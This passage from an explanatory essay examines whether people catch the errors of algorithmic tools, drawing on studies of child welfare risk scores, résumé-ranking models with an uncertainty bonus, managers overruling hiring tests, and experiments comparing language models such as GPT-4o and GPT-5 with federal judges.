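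If teams did reason this way, they were asking what an investigation is for, which is close to what Alkhatib and Bernstein mean by reflexivity. But Grimon and Mills infer this reasoning from the pattern of decisions and did not observe it. An engineer could also build a model that predicts the benefit of a visit.

The best evidence on departures from the score comes from children who scored 20 but whom teams screened out. These children later had far more harm-related hospital visits than average when teams worked without the score, but only slightly more when teams had it. The teams therefore seem to have become better at recognising which high-risk histories did not call for another investigation, though the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

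It is less clear whether the teams did better than the score would have done alone. State law made it impossible to test the score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated it, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams with the score did slightly better than the simulation, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

The effect on racial disparity was the opposite of that in Allegheny County. Without the score, Colorado teams were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it the difference largely disappeared. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

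### A second trial, and what has happened to the tools

A newer trial also found benefits, but through a different mechanism. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

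In Colorado, by contrast, the score had no clear effect on later reports or removals. Both trials indicate that a score can help the people who make these decisions, but neither had a group in which the score alone determined the decision. They therefore provide less direct evidence than the Allegheny fault about whether people correct the score's errors.

The Allegheny studies cover roughly the tool's first two years, so they can't show how later versions perform or how newer staff use them. The Colorado county made its score available for all families when the trial ended, and other agencies have since adopted the tool. But Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, report that Los Angeles County and Illinois shut down such tools over poor results and racial bias, and that Oregon followed in June 2022.

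### An agency where caseworkers had to repair the damage

Saxena and Guha also spent two years observing a child welfare agency where algorithms made the work harder. Caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into the algorithms. When the algorithms did not work as intended, they disrupted the agency's procedures and led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions. Caseworkers, already short of time and resources, then did extra "repair work" to get cases back on track.

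In an earlier study, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a midwestern agency that served about 900 families. Over eight months, they attended 55 meetings and conducted 20 interviews. The agency's staff used four algorithms every day, for matters such as the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking. The researchers found that relying too heavily on algorithms to support the agency's procedures could undermine caseworkers' discretion.

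These studies define algorithms broadly, to include more than learned models like the Allegheny tool. They have no comparison group, so they can't show how often the algorithms made a decision worse. But they do show that a caseworker may reach the right decision only after hours of extra work, which a comparison of scores and decisions would miss.

One simple tool did lead to better outcomes, according to Saxena and Guha. It was built around trauma-informed care, which takes account of how past distress affects a child. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions needed to use it properly.

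### The conditions for catching mistakes

| Condition | Allegheny County | Colorado county | Agencies Saxena studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | Caller's account and original records | Caller's account, records and colleagues' knowledge of the family | Direct knowledge of families, but caseworkers also supplied the algorithms' data |
| Time per case | Enough to check records; no average reported | Under 15 minutes for about three quarters of reports | Limited, with repair work on top |
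| Permission to override | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for flagged cases | Yes, within state law; the score came without a recommendation | Reduced where procedures relied heavily on algorithms |
| Feedback | Investigators' findings existed, but it is unclear whether hotline workers saw them | No sign that the benefits grew as teams gained experience | Caseworkers discovered problems when their work was disrupted |

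The Colorado teams often had only a few minutes more than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, so time alone does not explain the better results. Feedback does not seem to explain them either. Saxena and Guha cite research in which Allegheny workers had so little information about their tool that they made a game of working out how it behaved.

The clearest difference is that workers in Allegheny County and Colorado knew they had important information that the score did not use. Managers in Colorado trained teams with examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet state law required an investigation. Another child might have a long history and a high score, but the new allegation might not meet the legal definition of abuse. Grimon and Mills argue that deliberately leaving some information out of a score can make its users more effective,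 because they know what they are expected to add.

The mid-Atlantic judges also had information that their score left out, but most of them used it badly, so having such information is evidently not enough. Hotline workers may be helped by reports that describe what has just happened to the child, whereas a defendant's lack of a telephone number is weak evidence of risk. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

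Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool was introduced. Following the score isn't necessarily a mistake when the score is right. But child welfare agencies have high staff turnover, and the Allegheny workers who coped with the faulty scores had learned the job without a score.

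## Hiring: unusual applicants and the recruiters who review the ranking

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could open a family's records and find the history that a faulty score had missed. Recruiters seldom look that closely at an applicant. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a study of hiring for software jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. The firm in the paper gets about 200 applications per opening and rejects 95% of applicants at the résumé stage.

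Many employers use software to filter or rank applications. The software rarely makes the final hiring decision, but it can determine which applications a person reads. This matters most to applicants with unusual careers, who may need to explain their careers in conversation.

### How software screens out an unusual applicant

The crudest tool is a fixed filter, a rule that somebody chose, such as rejecting anyone with a gap of more than six months between jobs. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School, estimated that 27 million people in the United States are willing and able to fill vacant jobs but rarely get past hiring practices like these. In the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? ‘Hidden’ workforce* (2021), the report's co-author Joseph Fuller said that half of American companies filter out people who have not worked in the past six months or have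 a gap that long in their work history. Filters also reject veterans because they describe their skills in different words from the ones employers search for.

Fuller told WorkingNation, a media organisation that covers employment, that hiring filters together exclude many people who are 80% or 90% of the way to being qualified, and that no human ever assesses these applicants. If five independent filters each wrongly reject 10% of the people who could do the job, only 59% (0.9^5) of those people get through all five.

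Because a fixed filter is not a learned model, an employer could easily reconsider it by asking what a gap in employment is supposed to show. If the worry is that skills go out of date, eight months spent caring for a parent should hardly matter in most jobs. Fuller thinks employers seldom reconsider their filters because they reward recruiters for filling jobs quickly and cheaply, whether or not the new employee becomes productive or stays.

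He also said that companies with programmes for hiring "hidden" workers find these workers more productive and more likely to stay. But those companies chose to run a programme and presumably picked their recruits with some care, so their experience may not apply to everyone a filter rejects.

Designers fit a learned model to records of past applicants instead of writing its rules themselves, sometimes with absurd results. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one résumé model in which being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse raised an applicant's score the most. Amazon drew heavy criticism for a model that marked down résumés containing the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team".

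A hiring model may ignore an applicant's rare background. Many models, including one that Li and colleagues built, use a technique called LASSO, which sets a trait's weight to zero unless the trait improves predictions enough to justify keeping it. A trait that only a handful of past applicants had will seldom meet that standard, however much it mattered for them. The model then scores the person as if the trait weren't there, and the score may be average, which is too low at a firm that rejects 95% of applicants.

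Employers can now also give a language model a job description and a batch of résumés and ask it to rank the applicants. The model can connect running an army supply depot with a job in logistics even if the employer's records include no veterans, because it has learned about both from general text. In principle, that should help people whom a keyword search misses. But the same text contains associations between people's names and the jobs they are likely to hold, and a ranking based on a job description inherits the description's faults. Fuller said that recruiters don't update most descriptions very often, and that when they do, they get little input from people who are good at the job.

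### What a firm never learns about the people it rejects

A firm finds out whether it would have hired an applicant only if it interviews them. This is the same selective labels problem that hides how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In hiring, it means that new records correct a model's overestimates but not its underestimates. If the model overrates some kind of applicant, the firm interviews several of them, turns them down, and adds records that lower the score, but if the model underrates them, the firm interviews none and has no new records that could raise it.

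Suppose a firm has interviewed ten music graduates and hired none, though in the long run it would hire 20% of those it interviewed. The chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But a model fitted to these records may rank music graduates near the bottom, and if the firm follows the ranking, it will never interview another one.

Some suppliers take a shortcut that makes this worse. Li and colleagues describe models that predict whom recruiters will interview, and others that count every applicant without an interview as a failure. In both cases, a recruiter's decision to skip someone after 31 seconds counts against similar applicants later.

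Alkhatib and Bernstein objected that an algorithm's criterion can change only after the algorithm has made a decision. When a hiring model wrongly rejects someone, its criterion may not be corrected even afterwards.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues propose ranking applicants by their predicted quality plus a bonus for uncertainty in that prediction. They treat hiring as a "contextual bandit" problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may miss a better one that he has tried only twice. He should mostly play the machines that have paid well, but try the unfamiliar ones often enough to learn what they pay.

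Suppose applicant A has a background like that of hundreds of earlier interviewees. The model predicts a 0.30 chance that the firm would hire A after an interview, with an uncertainty of 0.02. Applicant B has a background that the firm has rarely seen, and the model predicts 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.10. Ranking by the prediction alone puts A first. Adding the uncertainty to each prediction gives A 0.32 and B 0.35, so the firm interviews B.

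In general, the score is *q* + *αu*, where *q* is the predicted chance, *u* is the uncertainty and *α* is the weight that the designer gives to exploring. The example uses a weight of 1, but B would come first with any weight above 0.625. Li and colleagues used 1.96, the multiplier in the usual 95% confidence interval, which would give A a score of 0.34 and B a score of 0.45. These scores are optimistic guesses about each applicant, so B's 0.45 is not the chance that B gets the job.

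The model calculates *u* from how far an applicant's traits are from the average of past interviewees, and a difference counts for more if past interviewees varied little in that trait. For an applicant with a single yes-or-no trait, the formula reduces to

*u* = √((1 − *p*) / (*np*)),

where *n* is the number of past interviewees and *p* is the share of them who had the trait. With 10,000 past interviewees, a trait that 100 of them had gives an uncertainty of about 0.10, and a trait that half of them had gives 0.01. Once the firm has interviewed about 400 people with the rarer trait, the uncertainty falls to about 0.05. The bonus therefore fades as the firm learns, and if people with the trait turn out to be weak candidates, nothing keeps them near the top.

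The formula is less helpful for someone whose traits are fairly common separately but rare together. Take a person with five independent traits, each of which one in ten past interviewees had. Probably nobody in 50,000 records has all five, yet the formula gives an uncertainty of only √(45/50,000), or 0.03. Someone with a single trait that 50 past interviewees had would get 0.14. The formula adds up the uncertainty about each trait, which assumes that the effect of the combination can be predicted from the separate traits. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubted this assumption when they wrote about people at the intersection of several groups. A designer could add the combination to the model as a separate trait, but only if they thought of it first.

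### What the bonus did at one large firm

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

The researchers fitted an ordinary model to data on the 2,617 people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then used it to choose interviewees from the 39,947 later applicants, adding new results to its data after every 100 applicants. A second model worked the same way but included the bonus. Each model chose as many people as the firm's recruiters had.

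| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models seem to have been far better than the recruiters at finding people whom the firm would hire. The model with the bonus did less well at this than the ordinary model, as one would expect when a firm uses some interviews to learn. But it more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees relative to the recruiters, even though Li and colleagues had not told it to seek diversity.

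The figures in the last column are estimates, because the firm never interviewed most of the people whom the models chose. The researchers based them on the results of similar people who did get an interview. If a model picked ten people with a certain kind of record and the firm had interviewed two like them, each of those two counted as five. This method works only if recruiters didn't choose whom to interview based on something missing from the data.

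There is some reason to believe that the recruiters weren't spotting hidden talent. The firm's software reduced applications to a fixed set of fields, so recruiters generally didn't see cover letters and never met the applicants. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been spotting hidden talent, the people who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who got past a lenient one, but they didn't.

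A more cautious comparison is limited to people who got an interview because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those to whom the model with the bonus gave an above-average score, and 6.3% of those with a below-average score. The difference is in the same direction as in the table, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance. Among everyone the firm interviewed, the models' scores predicted success much better than an imitation of the recruiters' preferences did. So the recruiters probably were poor at this task, but how much a firm would gain by switching is less certain than the figures of 27% and 10% suggest.

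Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary model with a quota, which had to choose people from each group in proportion to the group's share of applicants. The firm would have hired only about 10% of the people this model picked. Applications arrive continuously, and a quota over every 100 applicants forces the model to take roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, even when one batch has three strong candidates and the next has none.

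The other policy was to hide race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, while the share of Asian interviewees rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so once the model could no longer use that common trait, Asian applicants looked more unusual because of their less common degrees and jobs. Who counts as unusual therefore depends on what the firm records, and an applicant whose only distinction is in the cover letter would get no bonus.

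### Adapting without reflecting

The bonus answers Alkhatib and Bernstein's complaint about misplaced confidence in unusual cases fairly well. The score includes how far an applicant differs from past interviewees, and this affects the decision before anyone has given feedback. Since the result is an interview, the system in effect refers some unusual cases to a person, much as other systems do with cases of low confidence.

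But the model's criterion is always whether this firm would hire this person. Unlike the teacher who waived a course requirement, the model doesn't evaluate what a requirement is for. It selects a music graduate for an interview because it has little data on music graduates, and it would do the same for someone with an equally rare trait that had no bearing on the job. Any questioning of whether the job needs an economics degree is left to the interviewer.

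Being hired may itself be a faulty criterion, because it depends on the judgement of interviewers, who at this firm also graded candidates on "cultural fit". If they are prejudiced against a group, the bonus will send them more members of that group, but the model will learn from the resulting rejections to stop selecting them. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the workers in their data. Among these, the people whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get a top rating, while the models' scores had either no relation or a weak positive relation to ratings. With so few ratings, this is only mildly reassuring about the models.

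Exploration also helps the firm learn about kinds of applicants. Interviewing one music graduate is useful because others will apply. Interviewing an applicant unlike anyone who will apply later teaches the firm nothing it can use again. The formula still adds the bonus, so such a person may benefit, but the theory behind the bonus does not justify it in their case. A caseworker who thinks carefully about a one-off case, by contrast, does so for the sake of that case.

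The study also did not show the models learning much from real applicants, and neither model visibly improved over 16 months of data. The models could add an applicant's result to their data only if the firm had interviewed that person. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interview when the firm had interviewed only five, so the model learns from just those five.

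The evidence of learning comes from a simulation in which the researchers steadily raised the success rate of Black applicants until the firm would have hired all of them. The model with the bonus soon selected Black applicants almost exclusively. The ordinary model did so much later, because it had selected so few for interviews that its data barely reflected the change. When the researchers instead lowered a group's success rate, the model with the bonus selected far fewer applicants from that group once its data reflected the drop.

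This shows well how exploring helps with distribution shift, though real changes are rarely so extreme. The bonus might also work less well if every employer used it, since they would compete for the same overlooked applicants.

### Managers who overruled a job test

Unlike the recruiters at that firm, the managers that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied in *Discretion in Hiring* had a recommendation they could overrule. They worked at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and cognitive ability. An algorithm compared each applicant's answers with those of earlier workers and marked the applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

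The study's main measure was how long people stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Among workers who had already left, those marked green stayed 12 days longer than those marked yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those marked red. An early version of *Discretion in Hiring* estimated that introducing the test made workers stay about 15% longer.

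Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant and passed over a green one, or hired a red applicant and passed over a yellow or green one. They couldn't observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers with each other. For example, two managers might have similar applicants, but one makes two exceptions in 20 hires and the other makes ten. If managers make exceptions only when they know something that the test doesn't measure, the second manager's hires should stay longer.

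But in data from 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour for roughly a quarter of the workers, and found no sign in it that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. They concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all accepted jobs elsewhere would seem to have overruled the test. Managers also weren't randomly assigned more or less freedom. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for the mix of colours among each manager's applicants, but a manager may have made exceptions because the green applicants were unusually weak in ways the data don't show.

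The result is similar to the one from bail, where most judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. Unlike the recruiters in *Hiring as Exploration*, these managers could use interviews as well as résumés, but their exceptions still didn't improve results on average. As with the judges, though, a few of those exceptions may have been very good decisions.

### Reviewers with biased advice

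Employers also rely on recruiters to stop a biased system from discriminating, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of hiring systems partly for this reason. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether such oversight works. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

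The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to repay a lender. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid human resources staff according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right, and bankers according to how much one of theirs had repaid.

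About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a learned model that used each applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The rest got advice from a model that also used gender and nationality, and that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model's overall grade put one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The warning about discrimination doesn't seem to have changed how much weight they gave the advice, which adds to the doubts about the warnings that Wisconsin judges receive with COMPAS scores.

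People who decided alone had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the discriminatory model, the professionals favoured men, and Italians were also disadvantaged.

The Commission has summarised these results differently in two reports. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) stressed that the professionals largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both are true, because advice that people mostly ignore can still make their decisions more biased. Suppose that reviewers choosing between a man and a woman would pick the man 48% of the time without advice, and that a model recommends the man 80% of the time. If they follow the model in a fifth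 of cases and their own judgement in the rest, they will pick the man 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 48%, or about 54% of the time.

Ignoring the advice didn't make the decisions fairer in other ways either. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with a model as without one. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted better guidance on when to override the model, and believed they were better than it at judging individual cases.

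Participants saw the same six facts as the discriminatory model, so they had little chance to show that they could catch an exception by knowing something decisive that the model didn't. Most would have earned more by always following either model. However, the researchers had no separate set of applicants for testing the models, so the advice may have been better in this experiment than it would be for new applicants.

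People followed biased recommendations much more closely in a more recent experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among candidates for a range of jobs, using simulated recommendations whose racial bias resembled that of real systems. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. The candidates were equally well qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without rejecting a better candidate. This may partly explain the contrast with the European professionals, who had to weigh differences in education and interview scores and had money at stake.

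None of these studies tests what recruiters do with an applicant unlike anyone they have seen. Hoffman and colleagues measured the average quality of hires, and the two experiments measured bias between large groups. Neither measure shows whether a recruiter would recognise an exceptional applicant, since a recruiter who is biased on average could still do so and a fair one could fail to.

An employer with enough applicants could test this. Recruiters could pick 200 low-ranked applications they thought the software had misjudged. The employer could choose another 200 low-ranked applications using an uncertainty bonus and 200 more by lottery. If the interviewers didn't know how each person had been chosen, the hiring rates would show whether recruiters were better than the bonus, or than chance, at finding people the ranking had missed.

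### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may force the release of some information about rejected applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used human resources software from Workday and was rejected every time. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. If so, a recruiter probably did not review the application.

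In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin allowed his main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a software supplier might be liable as well as the employer. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

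Claims of this kind depend on comparing groups. If a system passed 20% of applicants under 40 and only 10% of equally qualified older ones, a court could examine that pattern. An applicant whom a model misjudged because nobody in its data had a similar history belongs to no such group, and would struggle to show that anything had gone wrong.

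## Language models given judges' cases

A language model can read the same briefs as a judge, decide the case and write an opinion, whereas risk scores and hiring models work from a fixed list of facts about a person. Researchers can therefore compare language models with judges on the same material. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have done this twice, each time reusing an experiment that other researchers had run on US federal judges.

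### A war-crimes appeal

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers altered the papers to make the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and to make a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point of law, either support the lower court's decision or not. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions.

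The defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, had a large effect on the judges, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other, which with 32 judges is a gap of about seven people. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

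Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, it followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details. Law students in the same experiment had also followed precedent. According to Tech.co's *Study*, about 85% of the students' decisions and over 90% of GPT-4o's did so.

Posner and Saran therefore call GPT-4o a formalist. Legal formalism is the view that a judge should reach a decision by applying rules and precedents, even if the result seems unfair. The legal realists of the early twentieth century replied that, in practice, judges' decisions also depend on their sense of fairness, their politics and their reaction to the people in front of them. Some realists think this is good, because a judge who notices that applying the law would produce an injustice can avoid it.

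It is less clear that GPT-4o was simply following the law, because Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, and a good judge may give a weak precedent little weight. Ignoring sympathy for the defendant is easier to defend. A likeable defendant is no less guilty of a war crime, though his character might properly affect his sentence. The experiment also does not show that the judges were reflexive, because a judge can treat a likeable defendant more leniently without asking what the law on war crimes is for.

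### Attempts to change the model's mind

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. According to their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the language model Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of *Judge AI* reported little success with these prompts, and the October revision reported none.

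The two prompts test different abilities. Predicting a panel's decision requires knowing how judges behave. GPT-4o predicted wrongly, but so did the law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed, who expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. A model told to consider sympathy may do so and correctly conclude that it has no bearing on guilt.

The post describes the model's formalism as deeply embedded in its architecture, but a few failed prompts can't establish that. Developpez's *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that Posner and Saran later suggested two other explanations. One is that language models learn about law from judicial opinions and textbooks, which present an idealised picture of judges who only follow the law. The other is that developers train models to respect certain limits, and the rule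 of law seems to be one of them. If either is right, different training could produce a less formalist model.

### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The accident happened in one state, both parties lived in another, and the case was before a court in a third, so the judges had to choose which state's law applied.

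Wyoming courts settle this with a rule, applying the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts use a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under a rule, a specified fact decides the matter, as with a speed limit. Under a standard, the judge has to work out what a general aim requires, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Klerman and Spamann assumed that the South Dakota standard required the law of the state where both parties lived, which gives the following correct answers.

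| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, so there were eight versions in all. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard.

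Posner and Saran repeated the experiment in *Silicon Formalism* with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and with several other models. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions in which each model followed the law.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
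| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-5 made no mistakes under either the rule or the standard, regardless of which party was more sympathetic. But evidently not all language models show this strict formalism, since GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released only a few months earlier, did no better than chance.

However, a score of 50% is hard to interpret. Each state's law is correct in two of the four boxes in the first table, so a judge who always applied Kansas law would score about 50%. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would too, because that rule is right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. Both judges would be consistent, and the second's only mistake would be not adjusting to the court.

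GPT-5 may also have had an advantage. Klerman and Spamann's paper was public long before OpenAI released the model, so the model's training data may have included a discussion of the correct answers. That can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 could have been trained on the same paper.

### Equity or inconsistency

Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the judges' departures from the law. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages, and judges who were guessing would have had no reason to favor full compensation.

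A preference for full compensation doesn't explain all of the judges' decisions either. In two of the eight versions, every judge followed the law, which called for a different state's law in each. But each version had only seven or eight judges, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

A judge who refused to apply the cap may still not have been exercising equity in Aristotle's sense, which means correcting a general law for a case it does not fit. Equity would require a reason why the cap was wrong for this injured person, and a judge who refused because they disliked all damages caps would only be following a different general rule. Posner and Saran allow that a judge's departure from the expected answer may have been deliberate, at least in South Dakota, where the standard gives judges some discretion.

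The contrast between a humane judge and an unfeeling machine also comes mainly from the war-crimes case. In the car accident case, which party was more sympathetic had no detectable effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

### Cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer

Neither experiment includes a truly novel legal question or a case in which following the law would be plainly absurd. GPT-5 could score 100% by recognising which test applied and finding the fact that mattered. That ability is useful, but the score may not even show that the model understood South Dakota's law as a standard. Suppose both parties had lived in Kansas all their lives until they moved to Nebraska a week before the accident. A judge applying the standard would have to ask why a shared home state matters, whereas a judge who treated the standard as a rule would apply Nebraska law without asking.

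Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers will make standards more attractive. Standards can adapt to new facts, but it is hard to predict how a court will apply them. Better legal search and prediction would reduce that uncertainty. The benefit depends on whether the system that makes a standard predictable still adapts it to new facts.

*Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889, is a well-known test of strict rule-following. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid, and the statute on wills did not disqualify murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own crime. A dissenting judge thought the statute did not allow the court to make this exception.

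A language model would almost certainly handle *Riggs* well, because law schools have long taught the case and many texts discuss it. A fair test would need unpublished cases in which applying a rule would defeat its purpose. Researchers would have to mix these with cases that look just as hard but in which the rule should stand, since otherwise a model that made an exception in every sympathetic case would get a perfect score. If they also gave both kinds to judges, the comparison would measure something closer to what Alkhatib and Bernstein mean by reflexivity.

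### The case for consistency

People who have done the same thing should be treated the same, but at present their treatment depends a good deal on which judge they get. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. This is reasonable if judges differ mostly by accident, but it would count a well-founded exception as an error.

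Consistency also makes a system easier to examine. A researcher can give a model a thousand versions of a case, changing one fact at a time, to see what affects its decision. No judge could decide all those versions without remembering the earlier ones.

But part of the machines' advantage in these studies comes from how the researchers made the comparison. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, each judge decided only one version of the case. The 52% therefore describes disagreement among 61 people, any of whom might be consistent from one case to the next, while the 100% describes a single model.

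Models can disagree with each other at least as sharply. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other side can get full compensation. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Someone who consulted both would therefore have received opposite advice about 96% of the time. Lawyers disagree about this question too, so neither model was necessarily wrong. But when a model keeps giving the same answer to a question the law leaves open, that answer amounts to a policy its developer may never have intended to set.

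If all courts used one model, its mistakes would also be consistent. Suppose 1,000 cases depend on an ambiguous sentence in a new statute. If each judge independently has a 20% chance of misreading it, about 200 cases will go wrong. If a single model has a 5% chance of misreading it, the expected number is only 50, but there is a 95% chance that no cases go wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. Higher courts often learn that a law is unclear because lower courts disagree about it, and courts using the same model would not disagree. But once somebody found the error, correcting the model would fix it in every court.

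### Posner's case for human judges

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad decisions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports that Posner returned to this point in an April 2026 lecture. He pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as GPT-4o did and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

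This argument is weaker than it sounds. Most people would not want law students as judges, but that may be because students know less law and have never run a trial, rather than because they respect precedent.

Posner gave three other reasons to doubt that AI will replace judges. First, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Second, courts belong to a complicated set of institutions, in which judges answer to higher courts and respond to political and social pressure, and it would be difficult to build a machine that took part in this. Third, models learn from judges' public justifications, which Posner calls the "official story", and these differ from how judges actually make their decisions.

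The war-crimes experiment supports the last point, since a model trained on those judges' written reasons would never pick up the influence of the defendant's character. But this counts in favour of human judges only if what they leave out of their opinions is mostly wisdom. Some of it resembles what Angelova and colleagues found in bail hearings, where one defendant's violent crime made judges stricter with unrelated defendants for several shifts.

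Posner also prefers human judges when the arguments on each side are evenly balanced, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This argument concerns accountability, and it would still apply if the model were right slightly more often.

Paar (2026) objects that models lack the social skills judges use to establish facts, the legal skills to assess those facts, and the ability to justify a decision. The results with GPT-5 make the objection about legal skills harder to defend for simple disputes. Neither experiment tested social skills, because the researchers supplied the facts in writing, whereas a trial judge may first have to work out which witness is lying.

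### What a missing clause would have said

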